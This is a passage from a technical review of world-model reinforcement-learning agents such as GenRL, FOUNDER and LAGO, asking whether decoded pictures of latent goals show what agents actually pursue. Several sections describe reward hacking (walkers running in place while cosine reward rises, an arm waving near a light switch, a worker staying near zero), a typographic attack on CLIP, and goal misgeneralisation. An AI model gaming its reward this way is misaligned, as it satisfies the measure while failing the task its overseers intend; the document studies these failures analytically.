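GenRL's encoder and decoder learn by reproducing images of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 4,096 pixels in total. An object three pixels wide and three pixels high fills nine of them, or 0.22 per cent of the image. World models of this kind usually measure the reconstruction error by squaring the difference at each pixel and adding up the results. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the greatest possible contrast is a white object on a black background. Leaving that object out costs

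9 × 1² = 9

Drawing the object but getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by 5 per cent of the scale costs

4,096 × 0.05² = 10.24

The loss is therefore lower for the image without the object, although most viewers would barely notice the change in brightness. If the object has half the contrast, omitting it adds only 2.25 to the loss, the same as a brightness error of 2.3 per cent. A higher resolution doesn't help by itself, because at 128 by 128 pixels the same object fills 36 pixels, still 0.22 per cent of the image.

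The same loss also trains the encoder, so the latent state may lack the object too. If it does, the picture accurately shows a target that is missing the object. The picture misrepresents the target only if the latent state contains the object and the decoder fails to draw it.

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from Hollow Knight, a video game with elaborate scenery. A world-model agent called STORM, which also works with 64-by-64 images, reproduces the scenery accurately but misses both the player's character and the boss it has to fight. A goal decoded from such a model could show the right room without the opponent.

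Yet STORM could learn a good policy in this game, so its latent states probably contained more about the boss than its pictures showed. STORM's world model also learns to predict rewards, which the boss affects. GenRL's world model lacks this signal because its recordings contain no rewards. A detail that has little effect on GenRL's reconstruction loss is therefore more likely to be missing from the target itself.

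Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem by marking the important objects in a few frames, typically 6 to 12. A pretrained network then tracks those objects and gives the world model a separate vector for each. This raised STORM's average score from 148 to 186 per cent of the human level in 13 Atari games where the network could identify every relevant object, but only from 81 to 83 per cent in 13 games where it could not. This is the pattern we would expect if STORM had been losing track of objects.

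Other models also have trouble with small objects. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a video in which a ball disappears from the reconstructions of Cosmos, a video-prediction model, while still visible in the input. The paper suggests the ball's small size as the cause but calls this speculative, and the reduced frame rate may also have contributed. Giving each object its own representation does not fully solve the problem. The method in *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (2026) does this for videos but sometimes fails to assign a representation to extremely small objects.

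An error of a few pixels can also reverse the meaning of a scene. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) examined frames predicted by IRIS, a world model that describes images with discrete codes. In the game Asterix, an enemy became a reward in the next frame, then an enemy, then a reward again. If a decoded goal contained this error, a viewer would think the agent was heading for an enemy. They found no such inconsistencies in frames from their own diffusion model, which predicts images directly. Its agent scored about 3,700 points in the game, compared with about 850 for IRIS.

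The arithmetic shows only that a small detail can disappear. The kitchen light, which takes up little of the image, is a counterexample. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival agent of the same name that turns a prompt into a single goal state. In one comparison, the researchers kept GenRL's world model and latent targets but changed the reward from similarity to the predicted number of steps remaining. Success at switching on the light rose from 0 to 92 per cent. The target must therefore have contained enough information for the task, though this could have been the arm's position at the switch rather than the light itself.

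### The blurred Minecraft pictures

Mazzaglia and colleagues trained GenRL's Minecraft model on about four million images that DreamerV3 had collected in the game. Even the smaller of two versions produced pictures of recognisable biomes (the game's types of landscape). The larger version's pictures had some more detail but were still blurry.

Mazzaglia and colleagues expect such targets to be good enough for "navigate to a beach" but perhaps not for "attack a zombie". This fits the arithmetic above, because a beach can fill most of the frame while a distant zombie covers a few pixels.

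The blur could come from the decoder, from the encoder, which determines what a latent state contains, or from the connector, which produces the target. Mazzaglia and colleagues say their main challenge was reconstructing the game's complex observations. Reconstruction starts from a real image and involves neither a prompt nor the connector, so at least part of the blur must come from the encoder and decoder. Comparing the decoded prompts with reconstructions of real frames would show how much blur the connector adds, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

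*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) makes this comparison for a different world model, one that predicts DINOv2 features, as LAGO does. It passes both predicted states and the encodings of real frames through the same decoder, and scores the images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Images decoded from real encodings reach about 27 decibels, a typical error of 4.5 per cent of the scale. Images decoded from predictions level off at 19 to 20 decibels late in a rollout, an error of 10 to 11 per cent. Both use the same decoder, so the extra error must come from the predicted states.

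The paper gives two plausible causes. The predictions may drift towards an average of several futures, or DINOv2 may discard fine texture because its developers tuned it to recognise things. The second cause seems less able to explain the gap, since encodings of real frames would lack that texture too, but it could still limit how sharp any picture decoded from DINOv2 can be. *DINO-Tok* (2025) supports this. It combines features from DINO's deep layers with texture features from a shallow layer, on the grounds that faithful reconstruction needs both. LAGO's decoded subgoals may therefore look smooth because the subgoals themselves lack fine texture.

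### Invented detail

Sharper decoders can mislead in a different way, by adding detail that is missing from the latent state. *DINO-Tok* trains its decoder partly with an adversarial loss, in which a second network learns to distinguish decoded images from real ones and the decoder learns to produce images that pass as real. This loss favours realistic texture whether or not the latent state specifies it. A viewer can see from a blurred zombie that something is uncertain, but a sharp decoder might draw a detailed zombie, or a detailed cow, from the same vague target.

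The fixed drawer in OGBench Scene is a mild case of a decoder adding content. Zhang and colleagues trained a small decoder that is a more extreme case. It drew the whole screen of the Atari game Boxing from only two vectors, one for each boxer. The network that produces these vectors gathers features from inside each boxer's outline, so the decoder must have drawn most of the ring from what it had learned over 10,000 training frames. It would draw the ropes just as clearly if someone removed them from the game.

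*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructs photographs as 256-by-256 images from four DINOv2 vectors called registers, which do not belong to any particular place in the image. Each image has 196,608 colour values, while the four registers together have about 3,000 numbers. The published reconstructions, which include a terrier, a curtain and an aircraft wing, show that the registers contain a good deal of information about the scene, but the decoder probably supplied much of the fine detail. The researchers chose these main examples after looking at the outputs, so the examples may be better than average.

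For prompted goals, the greatest worry is a request that the training recordings don't cover. Every stickman prompt decodes to some state of the stickman, and "pour a glass of milk" in the kitchen might likewise decode to a clear picture of the arm beside the kettle. This is an inference from how the networks learn, and Mazzaglia and colleagues did not test it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of FOUNDER, whose goals may not properly capture parts of a prompt that have no counterpart in the recordings.

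The milk prompt could go wrong in two ways. The connector may turn it into a valid state with the arm beside the kettle, in which case the picture accurately shows the wrong target. Or the connector may produce a combination of options that the encoder never produces, which has no correct picture. If the decoder turns that combination into a familiar scene, the viewer will mistake a meaningless target for a meaningful one.

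*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the image generator DALL-E 2, provides some evidence that a decoder can draw reasonable pictures from a kind of embedding it wasn't trained on. DALL-E 2 converts a caption into an image embedding in the space of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and a decoder draws an image from that embedding. When Ramesh and colleagues gave the decoder text embeddings instead, it still produced reasonable pictures. As a group, these were less realistic, scoring 16.6 against 8.0 for the normal method (lower is better). In the printed examples, the decoder also received the caption, which may have kept the pictures on topic.

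An invented scene can also look convincing but be wrong. Alonso and colleagues trained a version of their diffusion model on one map of the shooting game Counter-Strike. When the player walked up to a wall or lost sight of the surroundings, the model sometimes generated a new weapon or a different part of the map. This happened because the model had limited memory, not because the prompt was unfamiliar, but it would mislead a viewer in the same way.

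Mazzaglia and colleagues ran one experiment that could have tested this for GenRL. They trained separate world models on subsets of the walker recordings (only standing, only walking, only running, only free exploration, or everything) and then trained policies for all the walker tasks without further data. The full set gave the best results, followed by the exploration recordings. Running recordings were more useful across tasks than walking or standing ones. The standing recordings vary little but were enough for simple tasks such as lying down and sitting on the knees. The advantage of exploration may come partly from quantity, since that subset has a million images and the standing, walking and running subsets have half a million each.

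These results measure task success, not picture quality. The researchers could have used the same models to check the pictures, by decoding the running prompt with the world model trained only on standing. A smeared figure would have suggested that viewers can tell from the picture when a prompt is unfamiliar to the model, while a sharp figure standing still would have confirmed the worry that the decoder replaces unfamiliar targets with familiar scenes.

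### One picture for several possibilities

GenRL's picture shows only the mode of the connector's probabilities, so it can leave out an alternative that was almost as probable. This is likely to happen with flips, because InternVideo2 has trouble distinguishing their direction. If clips of forward and backward flips have nearly the same embedding, the connector has to predict both movements from nearly the same input.

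Choosing the most probable option for each variable separately can even produce a state that belongs to none of the possible movements. In this made-up example, three movements fit a prompt equally well, and three variables describe the body at one moment:

| Movement | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward flip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backward flip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cartwheel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
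| Mode | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each variable equals 1 in two of the three movements, so the mode of each is 1, and the result matches no row above it. GenRL limits this mixing across time because the connector predicts each state from the previous one, so an early choice narrows the later ones, but the variables within a single state are still independent. Mixing can't happen with only two possible movements, because the mode matches the more probable one on every variable where they differ.

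A user could look at the connector's probabilities instead of the picture, but these may exaggerate how certain the model is. Suppose one embedding covers two left-footed kicks for every right-footed kick, and the encoder gives the correct foot a probability of 99 per cent each time. The connector's loss, in the form that Mazzaglia and colleagues publish, is lowest when the connector's log-odds equal the average of the encoder's log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

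⅔ ln(99) − ⅓ ln(99) ≈ 1.53

This corresponds to an 82 per cent probability of a left-footed kick, although only 67 per cent of the kicks are left-footed. The exaggeration grows with the encoder's certainty about each clip.

A decoded image can hide uncertainty, depending on how the model generates it. Alonso and colleagues show this with their diffusion model and the game Boxing, where the agent controls the white boxer and the black boxer moves unpredictably. When the model removes all the noise in one step, its best prediction is the average of the possible images, so the black boxer is blurred. When it uses several steps, it generates one of the possible outcomes, and the black boxer is sharp. The white boxer is in the right place both times because the model receives his actions as input. The sharp image makes the black boxer's position look more certain, although it is just as hard to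 predict.

GenRL resembles the version with several steps, because it chooses definite options before decoding. LAGO's squared-error training is closer to the single-step version and tends to produce an average. FOUNDER uses the mean of its goal distribution in the locomotion and kitchen tasks, but in Minecraft it draws goals at random from that distribution, with a new one every eight steps during play. A single decoded picture from Minecraft would therefore show only one of the many goals that the policy receives.

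Committing to one version of an ambiguous task may also make it harder to learn. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GenRL and WM-CLIP performed about equally well overall, at 0.60 and 0.57, but WM-CLIP did better at flips. It scored 0.59 to GenRL's 0.48 with the walker, and 0.62 to 0.29 with the stickman. WM-CLIP rewards any movement whose embedding fits the words, rather than selecting a particular flip. Ambiguity is at most part of the explanation, though, because both agents failed completely at making the cheetah flip, while FOUNDER, which aims for a single goal as GenRL does, scored 0.97.

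### Information that the picture doesn't show

A decoded picture can hide something important about a vector, as Ramesh and colleagues showed with CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of possible labels. CLIP gave a photograph of a Granny Smith apple a probability of 100 per cent for "Granny Smith". When the apple carried a label reading "iPod" (a typographic attack), CLIP gave "iPod" 99.98 per cent and "Granny Smith" 0.02 per cent. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues decoded the embedding of the labelled apple, they got pictures of apples and never of iPods. Someone who saw only these pictures would expect CLIP to classify the image correctly.

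The probabilities make the change in the embedding look larger than it was. CLIP models commonly multiply similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so a difference in cosine similarity of only 0.085 can produce odds of 99.98 to 0.02. The classifier uses only that difference, while the decoder uses the whole embedding, which could still mostly represent an apple, and it drew one. The effect also depends on the word, since a label reading "pizza" left "Granny Smith" at 94 per cent.

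This applies most directly to agents such as WM-CLIP, whose reward is a similarity between embeddings. If a video prompt contained a caption or a shop sign, the words could change which behaviour earns the most reward, and a picture decoded from the embedding might not show it. The example applies to GenRL only by analogy, because GenRL's reward compares latent states. A similar mismatch can occur there because the reward compares those states after the decoder's first layer, while the picture also depends on all the later layers. If a difference between two targets survives the first layer but disappears in a later one, it changes the reward but not the picture.

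FOUNDER's goals, like Director's, can include information about movement that a still picture can't show. Wang and colleagues kept the world model's summary of past events in the goal state to capture more than the visible scene.

Researchers have long used reconstruction to find out what a vector contains, a technique called feature inversion. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted an image's pixels step by step until a network's internal features matched those of another image. The same year, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to reconstruct an image from its features in a single pass. Post-hoc decoders for latent goals use this second method.

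*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses such decoders to compare two VLMs, SigLIP and SigLIP2. They share an architecture, but SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as describing images and predicting hidden parts of them. The researchers froze each model, trained a decoder on 115,000 photographs, and used a vision encoder to measure how closely the reconstructions resembled the originals. SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. A vector from a model trained only on matching may therefore decode into a poorer picture because it retains less of the image.

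They also found good evidence that such pictures depend on the features and not just on what the decoder has memorized. Applying a single rotation to the feature vector of every image patch swapped red and blue in the reconstructions. This supports trusting the decoder about colour, but not about details that nobody has tested in this way.

The embedding of a whole image or clip is far more compressed than these patch features. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reconstructs images from CLIP embeddings of 512 numbers, about 300 times fewer than the colour values in the original. The reconstructions recover the layout, lighting and main objects, but fine details differ from one to the next. InternVideo2 compresses a clip even further, by nearly 1,600 to one, so small details in a decoded video prompt can hardly be reliable.

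DALL-E 2's decoder is partly random, so it can draw several different images from one embedding. Ramesh and colleagues point out that a viewer can compare these images to see which details were in the embedding, because those stay the same while the others change. The viewer can't make this comparison if a program always decodes a target to the same image, as GenRL's demonstration does.

Ramesh and colleagues also decoded simplified embeddings, starting with only the directions in which embeddings vary most and gradually adding the others. One scene showed food and perhaps a container when decoded from few directions, and tomatoes and a bottle when decoded from more. The specific objects, which a viewer notices at once, therefore depended on directions in which embeddings vary relatively little. If an agent's reward is a plain distance in a space like this, some other food may earn nearly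 the same reward as tomatoes, even though the picture clearly shows tomatoes.

### When a bad picture is a warning

One counterargument is that a bad picture can still be useful, because whatever degraded the picture has probably degraded the target too. Mazzaglia and colleagues make this argument about the blurry images decoded in Minecraft.

The reply holds when the decoder reconstructs real frames from the same environment well. A smeared decoded target then points to a fault in the latent states, as in the comparison in *Frozen Flows Forget*, and GenRL's reward depends on those same states. Similarly, if reconstructions of real frames reliably include the kettle but the decoded target for "pushing up the kettle" does not, the target probably lacks the kettle. The reply doesn't hold in Minecraft, where the model struggled to reconstruct real observations too. Blur there suggests a problem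 with the whole world model and doesn't show that any particular prompt has failed.

When a decoder or other method is added after training, a misleading picture may be due entirely to the method. *Readout Representation* (2025) tried to reconstruct images from a CLIP model's features by optimising an untrained image-generating network, and often got an image of a single colour. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* recovers whole scenes from CLIP's much smaller final embeddings, so the blank images are probably poor evidence of what CLIP's features contain.

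A good picture is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a sharp image can still be missing a three-pixel object, show an invented kitchen scene or contain a flip in one of two possible directions. Even accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee usable latent states. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes a world model that reconstructs and predicts scenes well, but its predicted latent states sometimes made policy learning unstable in tasks with a lot of object contact.

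For prompt tuning, it still makes sense to reject a prompt whose picture looks wrong. If the decoder was at fault, the user has discarded a usable prompt, but trying another takes little time. Accepting a prompt because its picture looks right is riskier, since the user may discover a mistake only after hours of policy training.

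## Does the agent do what the picture shows?

An agent may not do what the picture shows, even if the picture shows its target accurately. Some other behaviour may earn almost as much reward, or the agent may fail to reach the target even though reaching it would earn more. Researchers have separated these causes by changing the reward while keeping the goal fixed, and by replacing an agent's goals with correct ones while changing nothing else.

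### GenRL's reward

GenRL rewards the policy at each step of a rollout by comparing two latent states. Mazzaglia and colleagues write the reward as

r = cos( g(s_dyn), g(s_task) )

where s_dyn is the state that the world model predicts after the policy's action, s_task is the corresponding state in the target sequence, and g is the decoder's first linear layer. KL divergence would have been a natural measure, since GenRL's networks output probabilities, but the researchers found that the cosine made training faster and more stable.

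A GenRL state has one chosen option per variable. Written as a vector, it contains a 1 for every chosen option and a 0 for every other option. If there are 32 variables, the cosine similarity between two such vectors, before g transforms them, is the number of variables with the same chosen option divided by 32.

Suppose that only two of these 32 variables record whether the kitchen light is on. An arm that reaches the switch but leaves the light off could match the target on the other 30 and collect 30/32, or 94 per cent, of the maximum reward, even though the decoded target would show the light on. Turning it on would earn slightly more, but the policy has to discover that small gain during training. The layer g also weights the variables differently, using weights it learned while helping to reconstruct images. A light that covers only a few pixels may therefore contribute even less than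 2/32 of the maximum reward.

The reward also depends on which target state the program pairs with each predicted state. To handle a figure that has to get up before it can run, the program slides the first eight target states along the rollout and finds the step where they match best. It compares every state before that step with the first target state, then compares the two sequences state by state from that step onwards. If the best match begins at step 5, for example, the program compares steps 0 to 5 with the first target state, step 6 with the second, and so on.

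An agent therefore isn't penalized for holding the target's first pose for a while before it moves, although the decoded video shows continuous motion. This doesn't seem to matter much in practice, since GenRL scored 1.01 on walking with the walker and 0.93 with the four-legged robot, on a scale where an expert agent scores 1.

### Director's reward

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, which allows another kind of mismatch. Hafner and colleagues found that the cosine worked better than straight-line distance for Director's worker. But under the ordinary cosine, the worker can do well by keeping its state close to zero. From there, a small movement can point the state in any direction, so the worker can satisfy each new goal without going far.

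Hafner and colleagues' solution is the max-cosine reward:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m = max(‖g‖, ‖s‖)

Here g is the goal, s is the state the worker has reached, and m is the length of the longer vector. If the two vectors have the same length, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. Otherwise the reward is lower. With a goal of (3, 4), which has length 5, three states in the same direction score as follows:

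| State | Length | Cosine | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

For the state (6, 8), m is 10, so the reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. The state (0.3, 0.4) is the shortcut near zero. If the manager's next goal is (4, −3), the worker can get the full cosine again by moving to (0.4, −0.3), a distance of about 0.7. Moving between the two goals themselves would be ten times as far.

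An image decoder takes the whole vector as input, so it could draw a different picture for each of these three states. Under the ordinary cosine, the worker could earn the full reward in a state that looks quite different from the decoded goal. The max-cosine reward reaches 1 only when the state equals the goal. The problem is probably milder in GenRL because its discrete states all have the same length before g transforms them, although their lengths can differ afterwards.

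### One goal, two rewards

Wang and colleagues presented FOUNDER, the rival to GenRL, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025. It replaces similarity with temporal distance, the predicted number of steps between two states. Its mapping network learns from short clips in the recordings, using the VLM's embedding of each clip to predict the world model's state at the end of the clip. A second network must rebuild the embedding from the predicted state, which encourages that single state to retain information about the whole clip. For text prompts, FOUNDER also uses GenRL's aligner.

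Another network, D, learns temporal distance from pairs of states in the same recordings:

D(z, z′) ≈ c/T if z′ comes c steps after z in the same recording

D(z, z′) ≈ 1 if the two states come from different recordings

where T is the length of the recorded sequence. The policy's reward is r = −D(z, z_g), where z_g is the goal state, so the reward is highest when the predicted distance is smallest.

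Wang and colleagues also trained a version of FOUNDER that uses cosine similarity as the reward instead of temporal distance. Both versions use the same kind of mapping from prompts to goals, and a decoder would produce the same picture from a given goal whichever reward the policy used, but the two versions behaved very differently. The walker scored 0.19 for walking with cosine similarity and 0.94 with temporal distance, and the cheetah scored 0.21 and 0.81 for running. The averages over all 19 tasks were 0.52 and 0.81.

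Almost all of this difference comes from tasks that require continuous movement. Wang and colleagues treat standing and the kitchen tasks as static, which leaves ten tasks that involve walking, running or flipping. Averaging their results separately for the two groups, and including their tests of GenRL with both kinds of reward, gives this picture:

| Target | Reward | 9 static tasks | 10 moving tasks |
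|---|---|---|---|
| FOUNDER's single state | Cosine | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| FOUNDER's single state | Temporal distance | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| GenRL's sequence | Cosine | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| GenRL's sequence | Temporal distance | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Temporal distance lowered GenRL's average on moving tasks and FOUNDER's success at turning on the burner, which fell from 100 to 60 per cent, so it is not always a better reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that FOUNDER's advantage comes from its whole design rather than the reward alone. That seems right, although the reward was clearly decisive for FOUNDER on moving tasks.

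### The runner that stands still

In three of the moving tasks, Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine reward and the true score during training. The agents did well at first, but as training continued, the cosine reward kept rising while the true score fell to a very low level. The final policies appeared to run or walk on the spot, or moved forward extremely slowly. With temporal distance, the reward and the true score generally rose together.

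This is a clear case of reward hacking. A decoded goal could not have revealed it, because the goal stayed the same while the behaviour changed from good to bad. The published case study plots the two curves but doesn't include a decoded goal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing the agent directly with a single goal state neglects movement over time. For a running prompt, the goal describes one moment of a stride. A running figure matches that pose only briefly, while a figure that holds the pose resembles the goal at every step. In a made-up example, the runner's similarity to the goal averages 0.6 over a stride, while the motionless figure's is 0.9, falling short of 1 only because its state lacks speed. Holding the pose then earns 50% more reward than running. GenRL's use of a sequence reduces this advantage, because a motionless figure can match one frame of the target but not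 all eight.

Temporal distance may work because the network D is trained to predict the average gap between two states in the recordings rather than the shortest route between them. Suppose a recorded figure passes through the goal pose every eight steps. A state three steps before that pose is also 11, 19 and 27 steps before the pose's later repeats. If all four gaps are equally common, the estimate with the lowest squared error is their mean, 15 steps. The same calculation gives between 12 and 19 steps for every other point in the stride, so the runner gains little by stopping at any one of them. A motionless figure seldom appears in the same recording as fast running, so its predicted distance would be closer to the maximum.

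If this account is correct, D mainly separates running from standing and barely distinguishes one moment in a stride from another. That would also explain the result for GenRL, whose target specifies every frame of the movement. A measure that barely distinguishes those frames would remove much of the information the policy needs.

Wang and colleagues also found reward hacking in GenRL. An agent asked to switch on the kitchen light might only wave its arm near the switch, which resembles the task but doesn't complete it. Changing only the reward largely fixed this, so the failure came mainly from the reward rather than the target.

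### The same effect in a planner

LAGO has no reward, but its planner searches for actions that minimise a cost, which plays the same role. Barbeau and colleagues define the cost of a rollout with predicted states ẑ₁ to ẑ_H as

J = Σₖ λᵏ ( −τ log Σₕ exp( −MSE(ẑₕ, zₖ) / τ ) )

where zₖ is the k-th subgoal, MSE is the mean squared error between two latent states, and λ sets how much less the later subgoals count. The temperature τ determines which steps matter. When τ is small, each subgoal counts only at the step where the rollout comes closest to it, so the agent can pass by one subgoal and continue to the next. When τ is large, the cost pulls every step towards every subgoal, which favours a straight line.

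Barbeau and colleagues varied the temperature τ without retraining the subgoal predictor. In Kingdom, where routes often bend around deadly water, LAGO succeeded on ten-step routes in 80 per cent of trials at τ = 0.01, 60 per cent at 0.03, 10 per cent at 0.1 and none at 0.3. In TwoRoom, it succeeded in every trial at all four settings. From the same starting position, the decoded subgoals would look the same at every temperature, even though the agent in Kingdom usually succeeded at the lowest temperature and always failed at the highest.

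### How closely the rewards match the task

Wang and colleagues also compared each reward with the environment's own scoring formula on seven standing, walking and running tasks. They used episodes recorded during policy training and calculated the average reward and the average true score for each episode.

Their main measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if the reward ranks the episodes correctly, 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if its ranking is the reverse of the correct one. Regret measures how much worse the episode with the highest reward is than the best episode. They also used each reward to classify episodes as successes or failures. Precision is the share of episodes classified as successes that really were successes, and recall is the share of real successes that were classified as successes.

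| Reward | Rank correlation | Regret | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenRL | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GenRL with temporal distance | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| WM-CLIP | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| FOUNDER with cosine | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| FOUNDER | 0.54 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

FOUNDER's reward missed more than half the successes but never classified a failure as a success. Wang and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall in training, because a policy will learn any bad behaviour that earns a high reward. FOUNDER with the cosine illustrates this reasonable argument, since it had the lowest precision and produced the motionless runners.

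The correlations are a less reliable guide to what a particular policy will do. On the stickman's walking task, GenRL's reward had a correlation of −0.46 with the true score, yet the policy trained on it scored 0.83. On the walker's standing task, FOUNDER's correlation was −0.11 and its policy scored 1.01. Almost every method learned to stand well, so the episodes may have had few real differences for a reward to rank.

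A reward can also be inaccurate for behaviours that its own policy never tries. WM-CLIP had a much higher average correlation than GenRL, but its policies performed slightly worse across the 19 tasks. GenRL's correlation of 0.12 is therefore a reason for caution about its reward. The training curves for the motionless runners are stronger evidence of reward hacking, because they show what one policy learned as its reward increased.

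### GenRL's results in its own paper

The comparison so far relies on Wang and colleagues' rerun of GenRL, which produced lower scores than Mazzaglia and colleagues reported. Mazzaglia and colleagues give exact scores for 14 of the 19 tasks, with an average of 0.80, while the rerun's results for the same 14 average 0.67. The kitchen accounts for more than half of the difference:

| Task | GenRL, original | GenRL, rerun | FOUNDER |
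|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switch on the light | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Turn on the burner | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Slide the cabinet | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

FOUNDER's advantage on these 14 tasks shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07 when compared against GenRL's original scores. The original GenRL also switched on the light in nearly half of its trials, so GenRL's reward doesn't always make the arm wave near the switch.

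Wang and colleagues used the published GenRL code, the same VLM and the same kitchen recordings, and they kept GenRL's original prompts when testing it. They averaged over six training runs, while the original paper averaged over ten. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the fall from 0.46 to zero on the light task seems too large for that. They don't discuss its cause. They had to collect new recordings for the four-legged robot because the published data had none, which may explain the lower scores for walking and running.

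Half of FOUNDER's total lead over the rerun across the 19 tasks also comes from just two of them, switching on the light and making the cheetah flip. FOUNDER was much better at both, but a user whose task resembles walking or opening a microwave should expect a smaller benefit.

The type of prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues tested videos of a different simulated body performing the movement. For example, they prompted the cheetah with a video of a walker running. FOUNDER scored best in 11 of these 12 tests and was the only method to succeed with the cheetah. On five videos from GenRL's own collection, including a drawing and footage of a person walking, FOUNDER and GenRL were closer, averaging 0.84 and 0.77. GenRL did better at making the cheetah stand, scoring 1.05 to FOUNDER's 0.77. In Minecraft, the two did about equally well on two of five tasks, and FOUNDER did better on the other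 three.

A high average can also hide a task on which every reward does poorly. GenRL scored only 0.35 for running with the stickman in the original paper, although its recordings include half a million images from an agent practising that movement. The rerun scored 0.38, WM-CLIP 0.37 and FOUNDER 0.48. These methods use different targets and rewards, so their low scores probably share another cause, such as the quality of the recordings or the difficulty of controlling the body. A user could not detect either problem from a convincing decoded video of a running stickman.

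### Correct goals and failed plans

Barbeau and colleagues tested how many failures would remain if the goals were perfect, which changing the reward doesn't reveal. At every planning step, they recalculated the correct subgoals described earlier and gave them to LAGO's planner in place of its own predictions.

They also gave the same correct subgoals to DINO-WM, an earlier world model. DINO-WM uses the same image features as LAGO, and in this test it had the same kind of predictor and the same planning cost. The difference is that its predictor learned only how actions change the scene, while LAGO's also learned to predict subgoals. These were the success rates in Kingdom:

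| Length of route, in steps | LAGO, own subgoals | LAGO, correct subgoals | DINO-WM, correct subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 84% | 98% | 88% |
| 14 | 39% | 76% | 46% |
| 18 | 8% | 39% | 15% |

On ten-step routes, LAGO failed in 16 per cent of trials with its own subgoals and in 2 per cent with correct ones. Most of those failures therefore came from poor subgoals, which a viewer might have noticed in the decoded pictures. On 14-step routes, correct subgoals reduced failures from 61 to 24 per cent.

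Barbeau and colleagues conclude that subgoal quality, rather than the planning procedure, mainly limits LAGO on the longest routes. Their figures support this at 10 and 14 steps but not at 18. At 18 steps, LAGO failed in 92 per cent of trials with its own subgoals and in 61 per cent with correct ones, so about two-thirds of the failures remained.

Some of the remaining failures probably come from errors in predicting the effects of actions. DINO-WM did worse than LAGO on the longer routes, even though it had the same correct subgoals and cost. Barbeau and colleagues suggest that learning to predict subgoals also improved LAGO's predictions of these effects, which fits the results. Another possible cause is the spacing of the subgoals. Five points on an 18-step route are three or four steps apart, so the planner could enter water between them.

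The number of subgoals matters in the same way. With a single subgoal representing the completed task, LAGO failed every time on ten-step routes in Kingdom and also failed in TwoRoom. With five, it succeeded in 78 per cent of the Kingdom trials. A decoded picture of the final state could therefore be entirely correct and still give the planner too little guidance to reach that state.

In OGBench Cube, where the arm has to grasp and move a cube, LAGO also failed often when given correct goals. At the greatest distance, it succeeded in 11 per cent of trials with its own subgoals and 20 per cent with correct ones. A policy that imitated the recorded demonstrations, with no subgoals or planning, succeeded in 40 per cent, although that estimate comes from few trials. Barbeau and colleagues think the physics of grasping is hard for LAGO's model to predict. If so, the decoded subgoals could show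 the cube moving correctly across the table while the planner chose actions that failed to move it.

### The cabinet and the kettle

GenRL trains its policy on the world model's predictions, so an error in those predictions can prevent the policy from learning an action even if the target is correct. This may be why the robot reached for the kitchen cabinet but did not open it, since Mazzaglia and colleagues think the cabinet probably never opened in the recordings.

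Suppose the decoded target nevertheless showed an open door. The policy would need a rollout in which pulling the handle opens the door, but the world model would have had no examples of that effect to learn from. It might predict that the door stays closed whatever the arm does. Reaching for the cabinet would then increase the similarity to the target, but pulling the handle would not increase it further, so a policy that reaches and then stops would earn the highest reward available in the rollouts. Pulling the handle might open the door in the simulator, but the policy would have no reason to learn to do it.

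The kettle-moving task provides some evidence for this explanation. None of the kitchen recordings came from an agent practising that task, though an exploring agent may sometimes have moved the kettle by chance. Wang and colleagues tested five methods on it, each with different targets and rewards. GenRL succeeded in 35 per cent of trials, FOUNDER in 33 per cent, and the other three in 5 to 7 per cent. Since all five learned from the same recordings, limited data is a plausible common cause of their failures. But the recordings must have contained something useful, because GenRL and FOUNDER succeeded in about a third of trials.

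Missing data caused fewer problems for the walking bodies. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that random-looking exploration covered enough movements for GenRL to learn tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded. In a kitchen, exploration is less likely to produce a useful event such as a door opening. So a convincing picture of a new task is better evidence that the agent can perform it if the task is to hold a pose than if it is to move an object.

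### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also earn a high reward throughout training and then, when conditions change, competently pursue the wrong goal. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts. Unlike the motionless runner, which did exactly what its reward favoured, such an agent can have a correct reward and go wrong only outside the training conditions.

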